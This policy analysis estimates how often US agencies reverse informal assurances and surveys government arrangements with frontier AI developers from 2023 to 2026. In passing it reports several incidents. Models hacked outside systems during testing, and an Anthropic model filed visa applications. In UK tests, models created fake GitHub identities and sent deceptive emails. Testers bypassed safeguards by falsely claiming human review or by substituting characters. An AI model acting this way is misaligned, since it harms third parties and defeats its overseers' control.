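| Network security ruling, 2025 | Little for carriers; the public lost an enforceable duty | No |

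The FCC punished past conduct in only two of these cases, and the companies won both in court. The sums at stake were tiny compared with what investors put into LightSquared and Ligado. Those investors lost far more without any finding that the company had broken a rule, and the legal protection against retroactive penalties did not help them.

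## What makes a reversal more likely, and how likely is it overall?

LightSquared's investors probably lost more than any holder of an SEC letter, but a company cannot estimate its own risk of reversal from one case. It needs to know how many assurances have been given and how many reversed. No agency publishes the number of its assurances in force, so the table gives the number issued where a count exists.

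| Assurance | Number issued | Number reversed | Main cause | Did the agency punish past conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: SEC investment management letters since 1993 | About 1,000 | About 200, of which four took away protection with no rule in return | New rule | No |
| Finance: CFTC staff letters since 1975 | Over 1,500 by 2019 | Under 1% by 2019; PredictIt's in 2022 | Breached conditions, according to the CFTC | Not in PredictIt's case |
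| Finance: CFPB no-action letters | A few | Upstart's, at its own request | Slow approval of changes | No |
| Drugs: FDA trial agreements, 1997 to 2016 | Over 1,000 | Under 1% | New evidence, in Amarin's case | No |
| Drugs: HHS inspector general's favorable opinions | About 400 | One | False assurances from the recipient | Removed protection back to 2006 |
| Drugs: FDA policies of not enforcing | Unknown | Homeopathic products once, laboratory tests twice | Evidence of harm; change of administration | No |
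| Telecoms: FCC licenses, waivers and policies | Unknown | Seven well-known cases, not all harmful to companies | Another agency's objection; change of administration | Twice, and courts set both aside |

### One rate, worked through

The SEC's investment management division is the only office in the table for which an outsider can count both the letters and the withdrawals. It has issued about 1,000 letters since 1993, and staff have withdrawn or narrowed about 200 of them. If the letters stood for 15 years each on average, that is 200 reversals in about 15,000 letter-years, or 1.3% a year. At that rate, a letter has roughly a one in eight chance of losing some or all of its effect within ten years.

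Nearly all of those withdrawals were routine cleanup. Only four were clearly harmful, because they left companies with neither an assurance nor a rule. Dividing four by 15,000 gives 0.03% a year, a fiftieth of the first figure. This rate excludes the letters on derivatives, which a stricter rule replaced. The SEC's *Modified or Withdrawn Staff Statements* (2025) lists 37 derivatives entries, six of which date from 1993 or later. Counting all six as harmful raises the total to ten reversals, or 0.07% a year.

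The 15-year figure is an assumption. If companies needed a typical letter for only three years, the harmful rate would be five times higher, between 0.13% and 0.33%. The four clearly harmful entries come from only two decisions, too few to rule out a true rate three or four times as high.

The drug agencies' figures are similar. The FDA rescinded at most about ten of its 1,000 trial agreements, or at most about 0.25% a year if each agreement mattered for four years, while the company ran the trial and applied for approval. The inspector general rescinded one of 400 opinions, or about 0.025% a year if the opinions stood for ten years on average.

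### Weak in law, strong in practice

Insiders' accounts fit these low rates. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people about how agencies use guidance and how much pressure companies feel to follow it. The interviews took place between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and followed no fixed list of questions. He started with contacts at the Administrative Conference of the United States and asked each person who else knew the subject well.

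About a quarter of the interviewees were career officials still at agencies, 48% worked in industry, 19% were from advocacy groups and unions, and 7% were from elsewhere. Of the 100 people outside government, 58 had once worked in it. Nearly half of all interviewees were experts on either the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the FDA, and the rest mostly knew other fields such as workplace safety, aviation and banking.

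Parrillo concluded that SEC no-action letters are weakly reliable in law but strongly reliable in practice. However, the SEC was not one of his eight main fields, and this finding rests on a 1998 law review article and one anonymous former official. According to the article, the SEC appeared never to have taken action against a company that relied on a letter in good faith. The official knew of no letter that the SEC had failed to honor in an enforcement case, but said it might argue aggressively that a letter didn't fit the facts.

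Some other agencies also had good reputations. A former senior lawyer at the Transportation Department could not recall the department ever going back on guidance from headquarters in an enforcement case. He thought doing so would be bad government practice, even though it would have been legal. An environmental lawyer at a Fortune 100 company said EPA guidance protected a company "98%" of the time.

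Parrillo also explains why agencies disclaim so much. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down FDA guidance on how much contamination the agency would tolerate in food, because the guidance in effect bound the FDA not to enforce below those levels and had been issued without public comment. Officials therefore avoid firm promises in guidance. An EPA official told Parrillo that her agency uses phrases like "highly likely" instead. A disclaimer is weak evidence that an agency will reverse itself, since officials who fully intend to keep their word would include one too.

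Interviews like these can help explain why officials keep their word, but they can't measure how often officials break it. The "98%" is one lawyer's impression, not a count. Parrillo found interviewees through referrals, which are more likely to reach people who have spent their careers dealing with an agency than the owner of a small company that lost its permission and closed. The study was mainly about whether guidance coerces companies, and reliability was a side issue. The interviews ended in July 2017, before most of the reversals in the table.

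### Does a change of administration matter?

A new president's appointees usually withdraw a lot of guidance, but the totals are a poor measure of how many assurances companies lost.

| After the change of | What officials withdrew | Number | What it mostly was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Education Department documents on special education and rehabilitation | 72 | Old or superseded |
| 2017 | FCC approvals for subsidized broadband | 9 | Individual approvals, some only 16 days old |
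| 2021 | Agencies' rules on how to issue guidance | 22 of 32 | Formal rules on procedure |
| 2021 | CFPB statements relaxing enforcement in the pandemic | 7 | Temporary assurances |
| 2025 | CFPB guidance | 67 | Warnings about what might break the law |
| 2025 | Guidance, letters and internal papers across the government | 428 | Often obsolete |

The Education Department's withdrawal of 72 guidance documents caused an outcry, but the department explained that they were decades old, had served a limited purpose or had been replaced by newer laws (Samuels 2017, *Ed. Dept. Explains Special Education Guidance Cutbacks After Outcry*). It soon withdrew another batch, which included guidance on a defunct school program (Ujifusa 2017, *DeVos Scraps More ‘Out-of-Date’ Federal Directives to Schools*).

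The companies lost something substantial when the FCC revoked the nine approvals, which, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2017), let them offer subsidized broadband to poorer customers in any state with a single application. FCC staff granted four in December 2016 and five two days before the inauguration, then revoked all nine two weeks after it. In *Chairman Pai Statement on Revoking Midnight Regulations* (2017), the new chairman complained that the outgoing leadership had released some of its last orders without telling all the commissioners. NPSTC's *FCC Bureaus, Offices Rescind Actions Taken During Wheeler Tenure* (2017) noted that the one remaining Democratic commissioner thought the staff had not adequately explained the rescissions.

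In 2021 agencies undid rules as well as guidance. Under a 2019 executive order, 32 agencies had adopted rules on how they would issue and publish guidance. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) counts 22 that later revoked those rules, 19 in 2021. That year the CFPB also ended seven statements that had given lenders and other firms temporary flexibility during the pandemic. Its acting director had told staff he would rescind statements "conveying a relaxed approach to enforcement", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB rescinds seven policy statements providing regulatory flexibility during pandemic* (2021). The firms had always known the relief was temporary, but they lost it because new leadership disagreed with it.

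OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, lists 646 deregulatory actions in its *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192*. Of these, 218 changed formal rules, and the other 428 were guidance, letters and internal papers. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) notes that many of the actions removed obsolete text, including tax rulings on provisions that Congress had repealed years earlier. It also argues that whenever the presidency changes parties, the new administration reverses its predecessor's guidance, because this is much easier than changing a rule.

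The 67 documents the CFPB withdrew included both a 2020 opinion on programs that let workers draw their pay early and the January 2025 document that had rescinded it. In its withdrawal notice, the Bureau said that reliance on the documents didn't require it to keep them, partly because companies know that guidance is generally not binding. In *Regents*, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about disclaimers, so a company that had built a business on one of the documents might have had a case against the withdrawal.

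Nobody can turn these numbers into a rate, because nobody knows how much guidance exists. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Darklore Depository 2025* (2025), an inventory by a group that campaigns against regulation, found 70,401 guidance documents on agency websites, down from 108,023 a year earlier. The 428 official actions would be 0.4% of the earlier total, while the inventory shrank by 35%. Most of the drop came from one health agency, which removed tens of thousands of entries from its website but may not have changed its position on any of them.

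The SEC's list is a better test, because it covers individual letters across three changes of administration. The only entry from 2017 was a letter that expired on schedule, the 38 from 2021 followed from a rule that the commission had adopted under the previous president, and the two from 2025 were the crypto cautions. In those three years, new leadership took away no assurance that a company wanted to keep. A former SEC official whom Parrillo interviewed offers a likely reason: career staff, who write much of the agency's guidance, pursued a long-term plan as political appointees came and went.

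A change of administration is a strong sign that general policies, programs associated with the previous leadership, and approvals granted in its last weeks may be reversed. It hardly matters for individual letters on technical subjects.

### Other warning signs

A new rule on the same subject is the best predictor that an agency will withdraw an assurance, but it is among the weakest predictors of harm to companies, because agencies normally propose rules in public and give companies time to adjust.

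New evidence that a product is harmful or ineffective is more serious because it can defeat even an assurance based on a statute, as Amarin found. It also preceded the end of the homeopathy policy and stopped LightSquared's launch. No company in these cases kept its assurance by pointing out that it had relied on it.

The charity Caring Voice's breach of conditions led to the only clearly retroactive loss among the letters and opinions. Breaches predict reversal less well than this case suggests. They seem to be common, but none of the 336 entries on the SEC's list has a breach listed as the reason for withdrawal, and the CFTC tolerated PredictIt's breaches for years. Agencies seem to act on breaches mainly when they already have another reason to want to end the assurance.

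Objections from other agencies appear in only a few cases, but those include the largest losses, LightSquared's and Ligado's. Both involve the same company and the same set of frequencies, so they are weak evidence of how often objections matter.

### What the counts miss

Some errors in estimating the reversal rate make assurances look safer than they are. An agency can let a temporary letter lapse without announcing it, so lists of withdrawals rarely include non-renewals. Other letters remain in force for decades after anyone last relied on them. In 2022 the SEC withdrew letters from the early 1970s, some of which had probably protected nobody for years. Counting the years when no company was using a letter lowers the apparent reversal rate.

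Famous cases make reversals look more common than they are, because lawyers and journalists write about PredictIt and LightSquared, while hardly anyone writes about a waiver that the FCC granted and then left alone.

### How likely is a reversal?

For an individual written assurance on a settled technical subject, the risk of a harmful reversal is probably between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. This range is higher than the calculated rates to allow for unannounced lapses and letters that nobody used. The true risk is fairly certain to be under 1% a year, because the rates at three offices with different procedures and different kinds of company are all well below that.

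For a general policy on a politically contested subject, a 5% to 30% chance of reversal each year seems reasonable, with low confidence. The upper end comes from the CFPB's policy on no-action letters, which the Bureau withdrew twice in about seven years in force, or 29% a year. That rate applies to companies counting on the program to continue, because letters already issued survived the changes. The CFPB is also an unusually unstable example. The lower end allows for policies like the FDA's leniency toward laboratory tests, which lasted for decades before it became politically disputed. As a rough check, the White House changed party five times between 2001 and 2025. If a contested policy had an even chance of surviving each change, the risk would be about 10% a year.

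An AI developer's assurance looks much more like a contested policy than an SEC letter. The SEC's record depends on decades of practice, career staff who outlast political appointees, and thousands of routine requests that few people outside the industry care about. AI regulation has none of these yet. It also has several of the other warning signs, including a steady flow of new evidence about what the models can do and interest from defense agencies. However, the few frontier developers deal repeatedly with the same officials, so an agency that broke a promise to one would quickly lose the trust of the others. That might keep the risk toward the lower end of the range. Even so, a developer that needed protection for four years would have between about a one in five and a three in four chance of losing it.

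## What have governments informally promised AI developers, and what has already changed?

The rate at which governments reverse informal assurances is useful only to a developer that has received one. Since 2023 the US government has reached a series of voluntary arrangements with frontier developers. The companies made most of the promises in these arrangements, and officials have not publicly promised in any of them to spare a company from enforcement.

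| Arrangement | What companies promised | What the government promised | Protection from enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | To test models before release, share information about risks and protect their systems from theft | An executive order and a push for legislation | None |
| Executive order, October 2023 | Nothing; they had to report to the government | Standards and guidance | None |
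| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | Access to models before and after release | Feedback on safety | None announced |
| Testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Access to models before and after release | Testing and joint research | None announced |
| Testing framework, August 2026 | Optional access up to 30 days before release | Unpublished | Unknown |
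| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | Nothing specific | None |
| Deadlines, December 2026 | Dates for taking those steps | Nothing specific | None |

### The 2023 commitments and the revoked order

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced pledges from seven companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, and the AI startups OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information with governments about managing risks, including attempts to get around safeguards. The developer in the opening example has found the kind of problem this pledge covers.

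In return, officials announced they were drafting an executive order and would seek legislation. They also said they would "take decisive action to keep Americans safe", which is closer to a warning than an assurance. The companies said they intended to keep their pledges until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. Eight more companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, signed that September. No such federal regulations have followed, so the pledges have never formally ended.

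Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report to the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10^26 calculations, far more than earlier models had needed. They had to describe how they protected the model from theft and hand over the results of their safety tests. Part of what the companies had offered voluntarily became a legal duty within about three months. Officials had announced the order in July and had never promised to leave the pledges voluntary, so this was not a reversal.

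President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after he took office. This removed a burden on the companies rather than a protection, so it was not the kind of reversal that harms a company relying on an assurance. But a company that had already reported its test results could not undo the disclosure, and the officials who held those results now worked for a different president.

### Testing agreements that outlived a president

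Government testing has lasted longer. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, a new Commerce Department center, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and it would suggest ways to make the models safer. Late that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested one model from each company and published the results.

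SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes one benefit to the companies. Testers found that they could bypass Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request or by substituting characters in the text, and Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. Such help is the main reason for a developer with a dangerous flaw to cooperate.

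In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for regulation. On 5 May 2026 NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST said the center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI plan. It did not explain which terms had changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic lost anything. Either company could have refused the new terms, but the center would have kept the information it gained under the old ones.

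Developers often give the center models with some or all safeguards removed, so that testers can see what the models could do for an attacker. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the companies had not released. Experts from other parts of the government can take part, and the center can test models in classified settings.

NIST announced no limit on what those other agencies may do with what they learn, and the center could not have promised much on their behalf. It enforces no laws, so it has no penalties to waive and can at most offer restraint in how its own staff use the results. Even the FCC, which has far more authority than the center, gave LightSquared and Ligado approvals that other agencies then undermined.

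### A framework that officials did not publish

According to SecureWorld, the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review of AI models before release in May 2026, prompted by Anthropic's powerful new model Mythos. The administration chose a voluntary review instead. At the start of June, Trump signed an order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions the order as background to OpenAI's proposal for federal rules. Officials completed the voluntary framework by the August deadline, and its tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

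The companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting on 4 August, but the administration did not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its contents based on press reports and people familiar with it. A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, though a source told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees may have only limited access to it.

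The secrecy makes any assurance in the framework much less valuable to a developer. Anyone can read the SEC's letters, but a company that wanted to rely on the AI framework would have to remember what officials said in a briefing, and oral advice did not help the home-care provider in *Heckler*.

Critics have also raised concerns besides reliance. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. If customers start to expect the review, developers will find it hard to decline, even though it is voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter federal rules, objected that the public cannot judge a rulebook that only companies have seen.

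Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret, because developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. That reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model or the rules on what officials may do with the results. A developer would need to know both before deciding whether to take part.

### The accord and the instructions that followed

In the summer of 2026, AI models from several companies broke into outside systems during testing. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI).

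*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and make sure they do not hack other systems, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an outside auditor, and to have an independent board committee oversee all this. The companies also accepted that turning these measures into law might eventually make sense.

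Trump also signed the accord, but only the companies made commitments in it. He called it "morally binding", and officials announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He also compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

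A company might reasonably infer from this that the administration would not impose rules on it for now. But Trump told reporters that if people used frontier models for harm, "we are going to nab them", and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would do it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's, Mark Zuckerberg, both described the accord as a start. Companies that expected it to replace regulation would have been relying on the White House's attitude at the time, which could change.

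Whatever Trump meant, he could not make promises on behalf of private litigants. Duball reported the day after the signing that OpenAI already faced a class action in a California court over the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic had warned prospective investors that its models could bring "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

The voluntary approach changed within two weeks. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that by 13 October the administration's new AI task force was telling companies to report any rogue behavior by their models and fix it immediately. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and this incident prompted the instruction. Under the accord, the people checking the models report to the company's own board, so reporting to the government was an extra demand. Two days later, Gold (2026)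 reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had formally adopted its charter.

This instruction is the closest real case to the developer's situation in the opening example, except that officials asked for the report without offering protection in return. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that would read the report, and its vice chairs include Emil Michael, who became a Pentagon under secretary in 2025. Clayton knows the limits of informal assurances. He chaired the SEC when its staff withdrew the two letters on proxy advisers in September 2018, and that same day he issued a public reminder that staff statements create no enforceable rights.

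On 3 December the task force and the six signatories, with SpaceX now representing Musk's side in place of xAI, agreed on dates for the companies' pledges. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it plans to introduce its technical controls by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. All the deadlines apply to the companies. A developer with something to disclose would have benefited more from a commitment by the task force to decide by January how it would treat incident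 reports.

### Who can speak for the testing center?

Any promise the testing center makes depends on who runs it, and its director has changed often. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and SecureWorld reports that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director. The center has also been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

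In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The claim is plausible because it fits the plan a serving official had described a month earlier.

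Suppose an official at the center assures a developer that its model's testers will not tell other agencies about a flaw. If the testers report to the White House, the official may be unable to keep that promise, and the White House staff who see the results will not have made any such promise. The developer also loses the kind of protection that career staff provided at the SEC.

The move could help a developer because a promise from the White House may cover more agencies than one from the center. The president's staff can tell the Defense Department or the Justice Department to respect a promise, while a small Commerce Department unit can only ask. But a White House promise is likely to last only as long as the people who made it stay in their jobs.

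The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Developers that have never worked with the center now have less evidence of how it treats the developers it works with, though some companies may welcome the change because a published evaluation can embarrass them.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The most serious conflict so far between the government and a frontier developer was over the terms for military use of a model. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance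 of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the court's opinion, describes what happened next. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept a similar term, which it refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The exclusion also applied to contractors' work for the department.

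Anthropic said it was worried that the military could use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The department wanted to be able to use the models for all lawful purposes, and argued that a supplier with such objections might not be dependable. An appeals court in Washington accepted that argument by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work it considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press).

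Anthropic had won a separate case in California, where a federal judge found in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished it for criticizing the department's views on AI. The rulings do not directly conflict, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Anthropic has asked the full Washington court to reconsider, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026) objects in Lawfare that the judges relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to different threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*). Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would take the case, because it had overturned rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case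 Next?*).

This was only partly a reversal of an assurance. The department had used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions, then demanded that the company drop them. Any customer may ask for new terms and stop buying if refused, and an army has good reason to avoid software that its maker might restrict. The supply chain label went further, because it also kept Anthropic out of other companies' defense work. No official had promised Anthropic that it could refuse new terms without such a penalty.

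The case suggests that good relations with one agency do not carry over to another. The Defense Department excluded Anthropic even though the company was a partner of the Commerce Department's testing center throughout the dispute. The case is weak evidence of how agencies would treat a company that reported a flaw, since Anthropic was arguing over a contract.

### How Britain's arrangements compare

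Britain set up its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models. The institute tests models only if the companies agree. Ministers said from the start that it would not be a regulator, so it too has no penalties to waive. The British government signed legally non-binding memoranda of understanding on wider cooperation with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025.

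A developer gets about as little formal protection in Britain as in the United States, but the British institute has been steadier. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it, although the party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and access to models remained voluntary. The institute's budget is about eight times that of the American center, which receives $10 million a year.

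The British institute also publishes results that its partners may not like. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber safeguards switched off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. GitHub confirmed that this broke its terms of service.

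The institute had chosen these conditions, but the models belonged to the companies. Even a firm promise from the institute not to hold the results against the companies would not have stopped GitHub, or anyone the models deceived, from making a claim against them. Developers that hand over models without safeguards risk such claims in either country, and confidentiality does not remove that risk.

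English law offers a developer one possible advantage, the doctrine of legitimate expectation. If the institute clearly promised a single company that it would keep a report confidential, a court might hold it to that promise. The memoranda would probably not be enough, because a document that disclaims legal force is hard to present as an unqualified promise.

### Has each administration started afresh?

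Some of the record suggests that the names have changed more than the substance. The testing that began under Biden continued under Trump and spread from two American developers to five. Developers still give the government access to their models before and after release, and the center still sends them its findings. The 2023 pledge to have independent experts do some of the testing resembles the 2026 pledge to hire outside auditors. Five of the six companies that signed the accord had also signed the 2023 commitments. The sixth was xAI, which Musk founded only that summer.

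The argument that the Trump administration made a fresh start is that Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day, and his administration gave the testing center a new mission, renegotiated its agreements and removed a director over his ties to a developer. A company that signed an agreement in 2024 because it trusted the center's leaders and their focus on safety would find little of that left.

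The evidence suggests that government testing will continue, but under different control and on different terms. Both presidents wanted to know what the most capable models could do, and the companies wanted help and goodwill, so testing suited them all. Nobody had a similar interest in preserving the terms under which the institute first received the information. For a developer deciding whether to report a flaw, those terms matter more than whether testing continues, because it already knows the government will want the report.

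There has been only one change of president since 2023, so nobody can say whether the next will do the same. Changes of president may not be the main risk, because the unpublished framework, the accord, the instruction to report rogue behavior and the plan to move the center's leaders all came under one president, between August and October 2026.

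## Which protections for AI developers are written into law, and how firm are they?

No arrangement in Washington gives a frontier developer a written promise that officials will not punish it, so firmer protection has to come from legislatures. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, and the European Union has begun to enforce its AI Act. These laws mostly impose duties, but they also contain some protections: confidentiality for safety reports, permission to follow a federal standard instead of a state one, and defenses for companies that find their own mistakes. None of the three state laws stops officials from using a report against the company that filed it.

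### Why a statute is firmer than a letter

SEC staff could withdraw the two proxy-adviser letters in a day. Repealing a statute takes votes in two chambers and usually the signature of a governor or president, which gives companies time to object. Repeal also tends to spare past conduct, because judges presume that a new statute does not apply to earlier events unless the legislature clearly says so, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). The defense that Congress gave employers in 1947 for following official advice on overtime has lasted almost 80 years.

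New laws are less settled. New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025. Legislators then repealed that text and replaced it with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), nine months before any of it was due to take effect.

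A legislature can also write an end date into a statute. Congress did this with a law protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks, and the law lapsed for a time in 2025. A legislature can also let an official decide whether a protection applies, as California did with the part of its law that interests developers most.

### California's federal-standard route

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A large developer that breaks these rules risks a penalty of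 up to $1 million per violation.

The Office may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's incident-reporting rules. The federal document must aim to reduce catastrophic risk and set reporting standards at least roughly as strict as California's, but it doesn't have to require any report to California. A developer that declares to the Office that it intends to use this route counts as complying with the state's reporting rules as long as it meets the federal ones, and breaks California law if it doesn't. A developer that chose a federal guidance document could therefore be fined in California for failing to follow guidance that isn't binding under federal law.

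The developer can leave the route at any time, but the Office must revoke the designation once the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

Suppose a developer has relied on a designated guidance document for two years, and a new administration withdraws it along with dozens of others, as the CFPB did with its own guidance in May 2025. The developer keeps its California protection until the Office revokes the regulation. Until then, it must still meet the withdrawn document's standards, and the federal agency may have stopped accepting reports.

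The day after the Office revokes the regulation, the state's own rules apply. SB 53 provides no grace period, but California agencies normally have to publish a proposed repeal and take comments for 45 days, so the developer would probably have warning. Incidents it had already reported to the federal agency should be safe, because its protection lasted until the revocation. If it had discovered an incident ten days before the revocation and not yet reported it to anyone, it might have only five days left to do so, because the 15-day deadline runs from discovery.

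This would be a mild reversal. The developer would have to send its incident reports to California, but it would lose no immunity because the route never gave it any. The route covers only incident reporting, so the developer would already have been publishing its framework and catastrophic risk assessments under state law. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. One of those choices is whether to designate a federal document at all.

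SB 53 would do little to protect a developer whose unreleased model gives real help with a biological weapon. Its confidentiality clause covers reports of critical safety incidents and assessments of risk from a company's internal use of its models. A critical safety incident requires either actual harm, such as a death after the model is stolen, or a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, so a dangerous answer that testers caught before release would not count. The developer could still report the answer voluntarily to California's Office of Emergency Services, but that report might not fit either category, and the company would then have to rely on the state's general protections for trade secrets and security information.

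### What happens to an incident report

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and use most of California's definitions, including its narrow definition of an incident. They differ in who receives the reports and what the federal route covers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
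| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who else may see it | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Any government body | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| Public records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Limit on using it against the company | None | None | None |
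| What the federal route covers | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | The whole Act |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A truthful report can reveal the company's own violation. If a model escaped its monitoring because engineers skipped a check that the company's published framework promised, the report would explain how the company broke its framework, which is a violation in all three states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the report goes directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for that penalty. New York's new office must consider passing reports to the attorney general. Failing to report is also a violation.

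The exemption from public records requests keeps reports away from journalists and competitors, but an injured person might still obtain one through a lawsuit. New York and Illinois rule out private suits under their frontier laws, but all three states preserve claims under other law, such as negligence.

Officials can also share the reports widely. In California and Illinois they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety before passing a report on, while New York's office "may consider" them. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. That could help other states learn quickly from an incident, but the New York office could not control what another state's attorney general did with the information.

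Confidentiality also gains the least from being written into a statute. A penalty defense is mostly needed for past conduct, and judges are reluctant to change the legal consequences of past conduct. But a request for records can arrive at any time, and officials would probably answer it under the law in force that day. If legislators repealed the exemption from disclosure in 2030, reports filed in 2027 could become public.

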